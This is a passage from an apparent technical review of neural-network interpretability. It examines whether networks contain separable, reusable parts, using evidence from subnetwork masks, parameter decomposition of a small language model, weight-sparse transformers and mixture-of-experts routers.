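That experiment didn't test for a subnetwork that carries out "twice" for any verb. In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) point out this gap and look for such intermediate steps in other tasks. They call a network structurally compositional if it breaks a task into subroutines and carries them out in separable subnetworks.

In one task, the network sees four images, each with two shapes. In three of them, one shape is inside the other and touches it. The network must pick the image that breaks this rule. It could check "inside" and "touching" separately, or learn a single template for the combination.

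Lepori and colleagues trained networks to near-perfect accuracy and then trained a mask for one subroutine, such as "inside". They tested the resulting subnetwork on two sets of examples, one where the odd image breaks only the "inside" condition and one where it breaks only the "touching" condition. A separable "inside" subnetwork should do better on the "inside" examples, and the full network with that subnetwork removed should do better on the "touching" examples. If the network had learned only a template, each should do equally well on both sets.

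Most networks showed the expected pattern to some extent, but few separated both subroutines cleanly. In an image classifier trained on a rule that combined whether shapes touch with how many there are, the subroutine for touching was in a small, separable subnetwork, while the one for number was more spread out. Small language models that learned rules about grammatical agreement separated their subroutines more consistently if they had already been trained on general text, but pretraining did not help image models in this way.

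The masks may have created some of the pattern. When Lepori and colleagues repeated the analysis on networks with random weights, three of their results for the image classifier, including the one for "number", did not differ significantly from the random case. Their training method also rewarded masks for changing the computation. To find the "inside" subnetwork, they used a new task in which touching didn't matter, so images that the original network had learned to reject now counted as correct. Csordás and colleagues reduced that risk by training masks only on examples the network had already learned.

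Each subroutine served a single rule, so even the clean results show only whether subroutines can be separated. To test whether a network reuses a subroutine, researchers need several tasks that could share it.

### Copying inside other string edits

Mondorf and colleagues studied tasks of this kind. They trained a transformer with 58 million parameters to edit strings in ten ways. For the string A B C, some of the edits are:

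- copy: A B C
- echo: A B C C
- repeat: A B C A B C
- reverse: C B A
- swap (exchange the first and last symbols): C B A
- shift (move the first symbol to the end): B C A

Researchers trained a mask for each string edit, including swap and reverse, which give different results on longer strings. The mask selected which individual neurons' outputs to keep in the attention and MLP parts, and they replaced each removed output with its average. They trained the mask to reproduce the full model's output rather than the right answer, so that improving on the model earned no reward. As a check, they applied the method to tiny transformers compiled from known programs, and it recovered every neuron that the programs used.

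The copy circuit was the smallest of the ten, and most of it lay inside the other circuits. The circuits for echo, repeat and swap could also copy strings. The repeat circuit did so with 90% accuracy and the echo circuit with 83%. But the copy circuit couldn't do the other edits. We would expect this if several edits share a copying circuit and add something to it.

But echoing a string involves copying it, so any circuit that echoes must be able to copy most of the string. Overlap is also a poor guide to shared function here. The circuits for reverse, swap and shift overlap more than most, with about 60% of the smaller circuit inside the larger, yet they do worse on one another's tasks than several circuits that overlap less. A more direct test would be to remove the copy circuit from the full model and see whether echo, repeat and swap fail.

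The way the researchers removed neurons may also have fixed the choice of task. They held each removed neuron at its average value on copy prompts, so any removed neuron that normally indicates which edit to perform may have been stuck on "copy". This could explain why the copy circuit kept copying when given a swap prompt. If so, the circuit works partly because the removal method set its gate. When the researchers set removed neurons to zero instead, the results for single-string edits no longer showed the same pattern across tasks.

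### Combining circuits by union

Mondorf and colleagues then combined pairs of circuits by keeping every neuron that was in either one:

| Circuits combined | Task tested | First circuit alone | Second circuit alone | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat and reverse | Echo | 6% | 0% | 78% |
| Swap and repeat | Reverse | 27% | 12% | 56% |
| Shift and echo | Copy | 16% | 83% | 94% |
| Swap and reverse | Reverse | 27% | 96% | 45% |
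| Reverse and echo | Echo | 0% | 93% | 6% |
| Swap and repeat | Repeat | 0% | 86% | 0% |

Some unions could do tasks that neither circuit could do alone, such as echo, where one scored 78%. However, the full model already did all these edits with at least 94% accuracy. A union of all its neurons would be the full model, so adding neurons to a circuit can restore an ability without combining what the circuits do. Mondorf and colleagues suggest that a union may shift the activations towards those of another task that the model can do.

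The union of the swap and repeat circuits can't repeat anything, even though it contains every neuron of the repeat circuit. The researchers set neurons outside a union to their average values on the first circuit's task, which here was swap. This could explain why the second circuit's ability disappeared in the two worst cases. A circuit's behaviour therefore depends on the values of the neurons outside it as well as on the neurons it contains.

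### From 39 phonemes to syllables

Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026), in *CircuitTree*, combined many more circuits. They started with HuBERT, a transformer that processes speech, and cut out one circuit for each of 15 vowels and 24 consonants. Each circuit detects whether its phoneme is present in a recorded syllable. The recordings came from 20 English speakers.

Simple unions worked badly even for pairs of vowels, and Wei and colleagues identified two reasons. One is that some circuits keep only 2% or 3% of the weights and others 15% to 20%, so the denser circuit dominates. They corrected for this by multiplying circuit i's mask in each weight matrix by

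(d₁ × d₂ × … × d_N)^(1/N) / dᵢ

where dᵢ is the fraction of that matrix the circuit keeps and N is the number of circuits. If two circuits keep 2% and 18%, the geometric mean is 6%, so the sparse circuit's mask is scaled up by 3 and the dense one's down by 3. This is the kind of rescaling that Csordás and colleagues avoided, so a merged circuit is no longer just a subset of HuBERT's original weights.

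The other reason is interference, since a weight that helps detect one phoneme may harm the detection of another. Wei and colleagues therefore went through the matrices one at a time. They merged the masks for a matrix only if each phoneme's F1 score, which reflects both missed phonemes and false alarms, stayed within 0.02 of its original value. Otherwise, the circuits kept their own masks for that matrix.

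They merged circuits in pairs, then merged the pairs into fours, and so on. A tree recorded what each group shared, so a failed merge at a later stage didn't undo earlier ones. On the 15 vowels, this gave 81.8% accuracy, compared with 82.3% for separate circuits and 77.9% when they added one vowel at a time. The full HuBERT model scored 86.4%.

Finally, they built a system that transcribes syllables such as "ba" and "ab". A separate circuit determines whether the consonant or the vowel comes first. The merged consonant and vowel circuits then identify the two phonemes, and the system puts them in that order. It got 64.8% of syllables right, compared with 66.0% when the phoneme circuits shared nothing.

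Merging reduced accuracy very little, even with 39 circuits. Wei and colleagues also report that 99.5% of the matrices were shared by at least some phonemes, but only 30.3% were shared by all of them. These figures measure compatibility more than reuse. For example, if one circuit uses 100 weights in a matrix, another uses a different 100, and both still work with all 200 present, the matrix counts as shared even though the circuits have no weights in common.

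The full model contains every weight in the simple unions, yet it identifies vowels better than the separate circuits do. It must therefore contain other weights that offset the interference in the unions, much as the overlapping paths found by Jarvis and colleagues cancelled one another's errors. A cut-out circuit may work partly because the mask has removed weights that would interfere with it.

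The new ability comes largely from the design of the system. No phoneme circuit uses another's output, and the researchers supplied the rule that turns an order, a consonant and a vowel into a syllable. The circuit that determines the order works like a gate, but the researchers trained its mask separately and connected it themselves.

### Rewiring arithmetic

*Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks* (Shi, Ouyang and Qian, 2026) describes a network in which one part's output becomes another part's input. The feedforward network had three hidden layers of 300 neurons and was trained on pairs of seven-bit numbers, a and b. For every pair, it had to output a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b), keeping the last seven bits of each answer. Each answer had its own output neurons, so the network computed all five every time and didn't have to choose among them.

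Training included a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which drives many of them close to zero. To find the part that computes one answer, Shi and colleagues set each weight to zero in turn and measured how much that answer changed. They kept roughly the quarter of weights in each matrix with the largest effects, except any whose effect was negligible, and set the rest to zero. Unlike learning a mask, this method involves no further training, so it has less opportunity to create an ability.

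The extracted parts mostly preserved their own answers and did worse on the others. A stronger penalty made the parts much smaller and the last hidden layer more specialised, but the first hidden layer still served several answers. A penalty on squared weights gave larger and less accurate parts, consistent with Qian and colleagues' finding that weight decay does not separate channels.

Shi and colleagues then used the parts to compute a(a + b) in two ways, without any retraining:

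- The addition part computes a + b. The researchers round its outputs to zeros and ones and give them, together with a, to the multiplication part.
- The squaring part computes a² and the multiplication part computes ab. The researchers round both results and give them to the addition part, which computes a² + ab.

For example, if a is 100 and b is 50, the addition part should output 22, the last seven bits of 150. The multiplication part should then turn 22 and 100 into 24, the right answer for the full calculation.

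With the stronger sparsity penalties, both arrangements matched or exceeded the original network's average accuracy on a(a + b). Recombination still worked without any penalty, but the parts were much larger.

The scores need careful interpretation because Shi and colleagues counted individual bits. In its worst run, the original network got 78.2% of the bits right on a(a + b). If errors were independent, it would get all seven bits right only about 18% of the time. Random guessing would get half the bits right, which is 64% of that network's score. The answer's last bit is easier to guess, since it is 1 only when a is odd and b is even, so always answering 0 for that bit would be right for three-quarters of all pairs.

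Even so, this is better evidence that parts are portable than the unions of string-edit circuits are. The multiplication part still multiplied usefully when a sum from another part replaced one of its usual inputs. That is hard to explain if the part worked only in its original place in the network.

However, the original network could not have connected its parts in this way. Its multiplication part begins at the input layer and its addition part finishes at the output layer, so a sum can't reach the multiplier within a single run. The researchers got around this by sending the sum back to the input. The network had also already learned a(a + b), so recombining the parts did not produce a new function.

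### Does a mask find an ability or create it?

A subnetwork that can perform a task on its own may not be what the full network uses for that task. Csordás and colleagues cite Zhou and colleagues, who trained masks on networks with random, frozen weights and achieved accuracy well above chance. Because the weights were untrained, the search for a mask must have produced the ability.

This may be possible because a mask can, in principle, carry far more information than a full table of the answers. A table of sums modulo 100 has 10,000 entries and takes about 66,000 bits. The feedforward network that learned the two sums had more than 12 million weights, and a mask either keeps or removes each one, so it can hold up to one bit per weight.

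To check whether their masks had changed the computation, Csordás and colleagues applied a mask to about half of a trained network's layers and left the rest intact. If the masked half worked differently, the intact half should no longer be able to use its results. Accuracy fell only slightly for almost all the networks they tested. The exception was a large network on the double-addition task, but a smaller version behaved like the others. So masks on trained networks seem mostly to find computations already there, at least when researchers train the masks on familiar examples.

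Removal has the opposite weakness, because a network may contain spare copies of a circuit. In another test on double addition, the researchers removed the hidden weights that a mask had selected for one sum, but left the input and output layers intact. Accuracy stayed at around 90% on both sums. The network therefore seems to contain several subnetworks that can do the same job. A mask may select one of them, even if the full network normally combines them all or relies on another.

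These experiments show that some networks contain parts that researchers can extract and reuse elsewhere. To test whether a network combines such parts by itself, researchers have to leave its connections intact and intervene on one part. For example, Lindsey and colleagues changed an addition feature while a network was completing a journal citation, and the year it predicted changed to match. A similar test on the arithmetic network of Shi and colleagues would remove the weights for a + b and measure the network's own answers to a(a + b) and b². If the network uses its addition circuit to compute a(a + b), the removal should reduce its accuracy much more on a(a + b) than on b².

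## Can the parts be found in the weights?

Researchers who use masks choose a task and look for the weights it needs. Others look for parts in the weights without choosing a task first. In the most ambitious attempt so far, researchers split the weights of a small language model into about 10,000 simple pieces, and about 200 of these are enough to roughly reproduce what the model does at a typical token. But the pieces differ considerably from one run of the method to the next, so they may not be the model's natural parts.

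### Clusters of neurons

One simple method treats a network as a graph, with neurons as points and weights as the lines between them. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, looked for groups of neurons with strong connections inside each group and weak connections between groups. A standard measure of such a division is the normalised cut:

n-cut = Σᵢ (weight of connections leaving group i) / (weight of all connections at group i's neurons)

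If two groups each have 10% of their connection weight going to the other, the n-cut is 0.2. A random split into equal halves would give about 1. Filan and colleagues found that trained networks were typically easier to divide than networks with random starting weights. They were often also easier to divide than random networks with the same distribution of weights, so the sizes of the weights don't fully explain the result.

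A tightly connected group need not do a single job, however, and neurons may be the wrong unit. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and each doubles one of two input numbers. The neurons share no connections, so a clustering method would separate them perfectly. But if the two numbers are always equal, as in (1, 1), or opposite, as in (1, −1), both neurons work on every input. We can also write the layer's matrix as a sum, with semicolons between rows:

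(2 0; 0 2) = (1 1; 1 1) + (1 −1; −1 1)

For the input (1, 1), the first matrix on the right gives (2, 2) and the second gives (0, 0). For (1, −1), the first gives (0, 0) and the second gives (2, −2). Each of these inputs now needs only one part, although both parts use both neurons. Superposition creates the same difficulty on a larger scale. In Newgas's network, for example, every neuron contributed to every output.

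### Splitting a matrix into simple pieces

Parameter decomposition looks for parts like the two matrices in this sum. Each has rank one, which means that it reads a single direction of the input and writes a single direction of the output. We can write such a matrix as UVᵀ, where V is the direction it reads and U the direction it writes. The method writes every weight matrix W as

W = Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ + Δ

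Each term in the sum is a parameter subcomponent, and Δ is the remainder. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so in principle the method can find computations in superposition.

There are endlessly many ways to write a matrix as such a sum. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, choose among them with four aims:

- The parts should add up to the original weights.
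- As few parts as possible should matter on any one input.
- The parts that matter should be sufficient, whatever happens to the rest.
- Each part should be as simple as possible.

To pursue these aims, they train the subcomponents together with a second network. This network reads the original model's activations and gives every subcomponent a number g between 0 and 1 at every token, called its causal importance. They then run the model with each subcomponent multiplied by a mask:

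m = g + (1 − g) r

Here r can be any number from 0 to 1. If g is 1, the mask is always 1 and the subcomponent stays unchanged. If g is 0, the mask equals r, which can keep the subcomponent, shrink it or remove it. Training adjusts the masked model to match the original model's predictions, and a penalty on g pushes as many subcomponents as possible towards zero importance. The remainder Δ always has zero importance, and another penalty keeps it small.

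The third aim requires the unimportant parts to be removable in any combination, which is much stricter than requiring them to be removable all at once. If one part adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5, removing both leaves the score unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so both count as important.

The stricter rule also excludes invented parts. Suppose a layer leaves every two-dimensional vector unchanged, but the data contain only three directions, each 60 degrees from the next. A false decomposition could have one part for each direction, with Δ making up the difference between their sum and the layer's weights. On each input, the matching part alone gives the right output, so the other two look unnecessary. But keeping all three parts and removing Δ makes the output 1.5 times the correct size, so the rule rejects this decomposition.

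Two unrelated computations can sometimes fit into one rank-one matrix, so limiting each subcomponent to rank one does not always separate them. This can happen in Gibson's ping-pong construction, where several circuits share a block of neurons. To discourage this, an extra penalty is larger for one subcomponent that matters half the time than for two together that each matter a quarter of the time.

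Bushnaq and colleagues connect this penalty to description length. An error in a frequently used part affects more predictions, so a description must state that part more precisely, which takes more bits. They acknowledge that a short description of the weights in use is only a stand-in for a short description of the computation, which they have no general way to measure.

### From attributions to an adversary

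The method has gone through three versions. Braun and colleagues introduced the first, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in January 2025, in the same work as the 50-neuron model of compressed computation. Each part was a full set of weights for the whole network, so 1,000 parts took about 1,000 times as much memory as the network itself. The method estimated each part's importance from gradients, which can be misleading, and kept a fixed number of parts for each input. It recovered the known mechanisms of toy models only when its settings were within a narrow range.

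In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (June 2025), Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey replaced the full sets of weights with rank-one subcomponents. They trained small networks to predict the importance of each subcomponent, and tested the predictions by choosing each r at random. The new method recovered the expected mechanisms of several toy models, including two that the older method could hardly handle. However, one of the toy models was the compressed-computation model, which Bhagat and colleagues found works differently from how its designers thought. Recovering an expected mechanism is good evidence for the method only if the researchers are right about the mechanism.

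Random removal can also miss serious faults. If a prediction fails only when 20 particular subcomponents all have values of r below 0.1, a random sample has a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of finding the fault. The 2026 version therefore adds an adversary, an optimiser that searches for the values of r that most disrupt the predictions. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained without the adversary, it could later find values of r that made the masked model's predictions worse than random.

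An unrestricted adversary would make the test too strict. Suppose 10,000 inactive circuits each add an error of 0.001 with a random sign. The errors mostly cancel, leaving a total of about 0.1. An adversary that removed only the circuits with negative errors would raise the total to about 5, even though the model was barely using any of them. The final tests therefore make the adversary use the same values of r for a whole batch of texts, so that it has to find faults that recur across the batch.

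### Ten thousand subcomponents

Bushnaq and colleagues applied this method to a language model with 67 million parameters and four layers, each with six attention heads and an MLP block. They split all 24 weight matrices in these layers but not the embedding. Of the 38,912 available subcomponents, 9,972 ended up in use, and the average token needed 205 of those, or 2.1%.

Each matrix has a rank of at most 768, so an ordinary factorisation of all the matrices would need up to 18,432 rank-one pieces. The number of parts in use is therefore not evidence that this model contains far more computations than its width would allow without superposition, although the count could miss parts that the model uses very rarely.

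The 205 subcomponents reproduce the model only approximately:

| Subcomponents kept | Loss on new text | Share of the original training that gives the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without Δ | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant ones scaled at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

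Keeping only the important subcomponents raises the loss from 2.71 to 2.94, which lowers the typical probability of the right token by about 20%. The original model had already reached a loss of 2.94 after 12% of its training, so this removes much of what it gained from the remaining 88%.

Adversarial masking does more damage. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how far the masked model's predictions diverged from the original's. For comparison, guessing uniformly among all tokens would give a divergence of at most about 10.8. The divergence reached 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search, 3.8 after 80 steps, and 40 after 320. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents therefore matter a great deal. The researchers would like more robustness, but say it's unclear how much a faithful decomposition needs.

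The sparsity is not evidence of gates either. The importance values come from the second network, which has roughly 540 million parameters, about eight times as many as the model it is used to analyse. It also takes the whole text as input, including tokens the language model has not yet processed. Even without a gate, a subcomponent may be unimportant at a token because its input direction is missing from the activations.

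### Comparison with transcoders

The main alternative is a transcoder, a wider and sparser network that researchers train to imitate an MLP block and replace it. Lindsey and colleagues used a version of this method to trace circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Subcomponents, by contrast, are pieces of the block's own weights.

Subcomponents gave a lower loss than transcoders with the same number of active parts when Bushnaq and colleagues trained the transcoders in the usual way, to match the activations at each layer. This was true for three ways of counting parts. But the comparison wasn't quite fair, because they had trained the subcomponents to preserve the model's final predictions.

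Transcoders trained for the same goal did better than the subcomponents in the conditions they were trained for, with some raising the loss by only 0.23, compared with 0.42. However, the increase could reach about 3 when the researchers changed whether each transcoder received the model's original activations or ones altered by earlier transcoders. For the subcomponents, the increase stayed between 0.32 and 0.42. The transcoders had apparently learned to compensate for one another's errors, which makes them a less reliable guide to how the original model works.

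Transcoders also tend to split a general feature into narrower ones when they have room for more features. To test whether subcomponents have the same problem, the researchers gave the method between half and four times the usual number of subcomponents. The number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, counted somewhat differently from the figure above. This is good evidence that the method doesn't just use whatever capacity it has.

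A second test is less convincing. In this test, 57% of the features in a small transcoder had more than one close match in a larger transcoder, while only 2.7% of subcomponents had more than one in a larger decomposition. But subcomponents from separate runs are often too different to count as matches, so the low rate is partly to be expected.

### Attention that spans several heads

Because the method also splits attention matrices, it can test whether an attention head is a natural unit. If we leave out an adjustment for the distance between positions, a head's attention score (its query times its key) becomes

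Σ (x · V_c) (U_c · U_c′) (V_c′ · x′)

where x is the vector at the attending position, x′ is the vector at the other position, and the sum covers every pair of a query subcomponent c and a key subcomponent c′. Each pair makes its own contribution to the score, and the same pair can contribute in all six heads.

In the second layer, one pair of subcomponents makes the model attend to recent tokens. Its effect is strongest in a head that gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token, but it also affects other heads. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the pair's query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that normally attended to them. Removing any other query subcomponent in the layer had no noticeable effect on this pattern. If larger models work similarly, studies that treat each head as one part may split functions that extend over several heads and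 group together pieces of different functions that share a head.

Both subcomponents in this pair matter at more than 96% of tokens. Another query subcomponent responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", but usually matters only when "it" or "there" comes earlier, as in "there is". After "she", it is still strongly active, but removing it makes little difference. This seems to be because two key subcomponents respond to words like "it" and "there", and without those words the query has nothing to match.

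This resembles a gate because the verb is present in both cases and a second signal determines whether it affects attention, but the researchers inferred this arrangement from the weights and text examples. A direct test would add or remove the key's signal while leaving the verb unchanged. The mechanism is also crude, since a verb sometimes attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

### Predicting a pronoun

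Bushnaq and colleagues learned new importance values for a single prompt to find the subcomponents behind a particular prediction. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. When the search included the adversary, 150 subcomponents remained, counting a subcomponent separately at each position where the model used it.

Two routes contributed most to the answer. In one, subcomponents in the first layer detect that "princess" is female, and attention in the fourth layer carries this information to "lost". Removing one subcomponent that writes the result of this attention changed the model's top prediction to "his". The other route starts from "lost" and makes a pronoun more likely through the third layer's MLP block.

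Without the adversary, the search kept only six subcomponents, which closely match these two routes. Running them with everything else removed gave "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than in the full model. When the adversary could choose which other subcomponents to keep, the probability fell below 0.0005. The six are enough to predict "her", but they can't suppress other routes that lead to other words. Even with the circuit of 150, the adversary reduced the probability to 0.443. Many circuits isolated in earlier studies may be similarly incomplete, because researchers often tested them with everything else removed.

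Changing "princess" to "prince" gave a circuit of 160 subcomponents for predicting "his". Of the 150 subcomponents in the first circuit, 95 appeared again at the same positions, including the route from "lost". The shared route is consistent with reuse, although the prompts differ by only one word. The small circuit for "prince" also predicted "his" when given the "princess" prompt. Male pronouns may therefore be the model's default, which evidence of a female subject can override, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer unless features for known names prevent it.

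### Closing a bracket

The model also learned to close brackets. In the prompt "< u , v >", it gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.547 after v. The circuit has 158 subcomponents, many of which specialise in brackets or similar punctuation.

Attention carries information about the opening bracket in several layers. The second layer brings some of it to v, which helps form a query in the third layer to match an opening bracket, so the layers work partly in sequence. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the subcomponents that write the third layer's attention results at v, the probability of the right bracket fell to 0.02, while the probability of an ordinary closing parenthesis rose from 0.079 to 0.279. The model still predicted a closing bracket of some kind, but had lost the information about which one.

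Removing two subcomponents from later MLP blocks had a similar effect. Removing one reduced the probability of the correct bracket to 0.158, removing the other reduced it to 0.243, and removing both reduced it to 0.046. The removals damaged only part of one behaviour, which suggests that the model handles "close something" partly separately from "close an angled bracket".

The circuit also includes the pair of subcomponents that makes the second layer attend to recent tokens. In the fourth layer, the same key subcomponent helps the model attend to "princess" in one prompt and to "u" in the other. The model therefore seems to reuse general subcomponents to move information between positions. But these subcomponents are active almost everywhere, so reusing them doesn't require a signal to select them.

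### Changing one subcomponent

If a subcomponent does a particular job, changing it should affect that job and little else. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on emoticons such as ":)". They chose a subcomponent that responds to the first character of an emoticon but not to the same character elsewhere. They then replaced the direction it writes with the direction for "o", so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces.

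The edit worked but had some effects on other text. For comparison, the researchers trained low-rank adapters, which make small additions to a weight matrix. An adapter trained on ten examples did less damage than the manual edit to text near the emoticons, but more elsewhere. An adapter trained on 947 examples did less damage in both places. The researchers deliberately chose a task with a few clearly specialised subcomponents, so the result shows that such edits are possible, but not how often they would work.

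A member of the team later used the same decomposition to remove the model's ability to predict German. The first attempt rescaled 16 subcomponents related to German, but usually also damaged French, Spanish and Italian. Most of the 16 had labels that described foreign text in general, and only one had a label that mentioned German alone. The next attempt trained only the strength of that one subcomponent.

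This method could reduce German predictions to chance with only four German training tokens and little damage to English. Low-rank adapters needed 32 tokens to do the same. Although training aimed to preserve only English, the better solution left French and Spanish almost unaffected, while the adapters often damaged both. An adapter restricted to the same weight matrix also damaged other languages, so location alone can't explain the difference.

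This is encouraging evidence of separability, but it has several limitations. The four-token figure doesn't count the German text used to find and label the subcomponent. The edit also damaged Italian, and closer inspection suggested that the subcomponent isn't specific to German. More importantly, the better solution reversed the subcomponent's sign instead of removing it. A reversed subcomponent pushes predictions in the wrong direction, so the result doesn't show that the model depends on it for German to the same extent. It would also help to know whether an edit based on sparse autoencoder features could do as well.

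### Training models with sparse weights

Another approach is to train a model so that its parts are easier to separate. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

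They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between two kinds of closing quotation mark. They trained masks to remove neurons and other small units, and held each removed unit at its average value. For the same accuracy on a task, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit from the sparse model severely harmed its performance on the task.

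Part of the difference in size may come from how it was measured. Gao and colleagues counted connections, and any given set of neurons has far fewer connections in a sparse model than in a dense one. Their test of sufficiency was also less strict than one in which an adversary chooses what to remove. Still, some of the circuits are small enough to understand completely.

The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron in the first MLP block detects an opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes double from single marks. An attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the mark and the second's to determine which kind to produce. The main parts of this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so they may also contribute to other behaviour. Only some of the units kept the same meaning across all the training data.

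Another circuit determines whether a list is inside another list. One attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over the text so far, and a second becomes active only when this average is high enough. The average falls as the text gets longer, so the circuit may miss nesting in long lists. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens, but only 0.02 among 100. Gao and colleagues confirmed that the complete model failed on longer lists, as expected from the circuit.

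Ordinary models of similar ability made the same error. This is the best evidence here that we can learn about ordinary models from the sparse circuits, although different mechanisms can produce the same error. Gao and colleagues also trained sparse models together with "bridges" that translate between their activations and those of an ordinary model. If the two models can exchange activations at every layer and still predict well, we may be able to use the sparse one to explain how the ordinary one works. The results so far are preliminary.

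With the total number of parameters fixed, making the weights sparser gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Wider models improved this trade-off, but it remains difficult to keep circuits easy to interpret beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Gao and colleagues describe sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and doubt that they will ever match the most capable models.

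There are two possible reasons why sparse models need to be larger to perform as well as ordinary ones. Ordinary models may contain much the same circuits in superposition, and separating them takes more neurons. Or ordinary training may find more entangled solutions that work better for a given size. The smaller circuits in sparse models aren't evidence for either explanation, because the researchers imposed the sparsity. Bridges could help to distinguish the two explanations if the sparse model's circuits predicted the effects of interventions inside the ordinary one.

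### Would the method find parts in any network?

Parameter decomposition rewards solutions in which few parts matter on each input, so finding such a solution is not surprising in itself. Bushnaq and colleagues explicitly assume that a typical network does not use all its mechanisms equally on every input. They write that decomposing a network into separate functional units would be impossible without this kind of modularity. Their method therefore assumes part of the library hypothesis.

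The assumption could still have failed in practice. The subcomponents must add up to the model's own weights, and the important ones must preserve its predictions while the others vary. A completely tangled network should need most of its subcomponents on every input, or lose much of its accuracy. The language model needed only 2.1% of its subcomponents, but it also lost accuracy and the adversary could still disrupt it, so its parts were only partly separated.

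An untrained network would be a useful comparison. Filan and colleagues compared trained networks with random ones, and Lepori and colleagues did the same for masks. If the method also found small sets of important subcomponents in a network with random or shuffled weights, sparsity would be little evidence of structure learned in training. The evidence would be much stronger if such a network needed far more of its subcomponents for the same accuracy.

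One commenter raised a related concern that the method favours parts that matter at only a few tokens, while the most important computations in a model might be active much more often. The method can represent such computations, since it found subcomponents that matter at nearly every token. But the penalty on frequent use may lead it to split a general computation into narrower parts, although the requirement that parts be removable in any combination limits this.

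The greatest difficulty is that separate runs do not find the same parts. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with different random starting points, matched each subcomponent with the most similar one in another run, and averaged the similarities. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, the average was 0.52 for the directions that subcomponents read and 0.48 for those they write. For whole subcomponents it was only 0.28, an angle of about 74 degrees, though this is far above the 0.01 they measured before training.

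Standard transcoders were more consistent, with average similarities of 0.81 and 0.61 for the two main types. Transcoders trained on the model's final predictions scored 0.44 and 0.35, so the training goal may explain some of the difference. Runs might also divide the same group of subcomponents differently, but grouping subcomponents that tend to matter together raised the similarity only to 0.32.

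Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions, and that faithfulness matters more than consistency. This would be compatible with separability, because we can sometimes divide the same computation in several useful ways. But it would weaken the idea of a library with a definite set of circuits, since the circuits we found would depend partly on the decomposition run.

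A better test would compare the parts' effects rather than their directions. Researchers could decompose the same model several times, find the subcomponent most associated with German in each run, and remove it. If each removal impaired the model's German but not its French, the separation between the two languages would probably be in the model itself, even if the subcomponents' weights differed between runs.

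## Do modules specialise when a router is built in?

Mixture-of-experts models have separate modules and a router that chooses among them, so researchers don't have to search for either. In language models, these modules specialise, but rarely in a single subject, and the neurons that matter to one subject are usually spread across many modules. Modules match subjects much better when researchers change the training to encourage this.

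### One token, four experts

A mixture-of-experts layer replaces a transformer's MLP block with several smaller ones, called experts. For each token, the router computes a score rᵢ for every expert from the token's vector x. It then turns the scores into probabilities pᵢ in proportion to exp(rᵢ), as the gating network of Jacobs and colleagues did. Only the k experts with the highest probabilities run. The layer adds up their outputs, weighted by probability:

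y = Σ pᵢ Eᵢ(x), summed over the k chosen experts

Suppose a layer has four experts, k is 2, and a token's scores are 2, 1, 0 and −1. The probabilities are about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, so only experts 1 and 2 run. If their outputs are (1, 0) and (0, 2), the layer's output is their sum weighted by these probabilities, about (0.64, 0.47). Some models rescale the chosen probabilities to add up to 1, which here would make them 0.73 and 0.27. Some also add a shared expert that runs for every token.

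Engineers build routers into models mainly to save computation, since a model can then have many more weights than it uses on any one token. The router's scores determine which weights run, by design, so changing the scores by hand changes which weights run. But this design doesn't guarantee that an expert does one identifiable job, or that the model reuses the expert for that job in different contexts.

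### Collapse and its remedy

Routers often collapse, meaning they come to use only a few experts. An expert that the router selects more often early on gets more training, so it improves faster and the router selects it even more. In the example, experts 3 and 4 don't run, so they learn nothing from the token, and the router gets no signal about whether they would have done better.

The usual remedy is a load-balancing loss, which developers add to the ordinary training loss:

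balancing loss = n Σᵢ fᵢ Pᵢ

n is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of tokens that the router sends to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability that the router assigns to that expert. With four experts and k = 2, the loss is 4 × 4 × (0.5 × 0.25) = 2 if the experts are used evenly. If every token goes to experts 1 and 2 with probability 0.5 each, the loss is 4 × 2 × (1 × 0.5) = 4.

This remedy can work against specialisation. Suppose the model computes the loss over a single medical document. Sending all its tokens to the same two experts would incur the higher loss, so training pushes the router to spread them over all four. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) suggests this as one reason experts don't specialise in broad subjects. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) tried to keep each document's tokens within a small set of experts, and found that the conflict with the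 loss made training unstable. Computing the loss over many documents at once largely removed the conflict, because the router could then use different experts for different documents.

Kirsch, Kunze and Barber avoided collapse without a balancing term in *Modular Networks* (2018). For each training example, their method stores the best choice of modules it has found. It regularly samples a few alternatives from the router and switches to one if it explains the example better. Between these checks, it updates the modules and the router many times to fit the stored choices. Kirsch and colleagues found that the modules collapsed with too few updates between checks.

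In a small recurrent language model, choosing one of 15 modules for each word gave a test perplexity of 229.7, compared with 247.4 for a single fixed module. (A model with a perplexity of 200 is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 200 equally likely words, so lower is better.) Some modules specialised in numerals, the beginnings of sentences or the word "the". However, choosing three of the 15 was slightly worse than always using the same three. In an image classifier, the modules improved accuracy on the training images but not on new ones, because the router overfitted to particular features.

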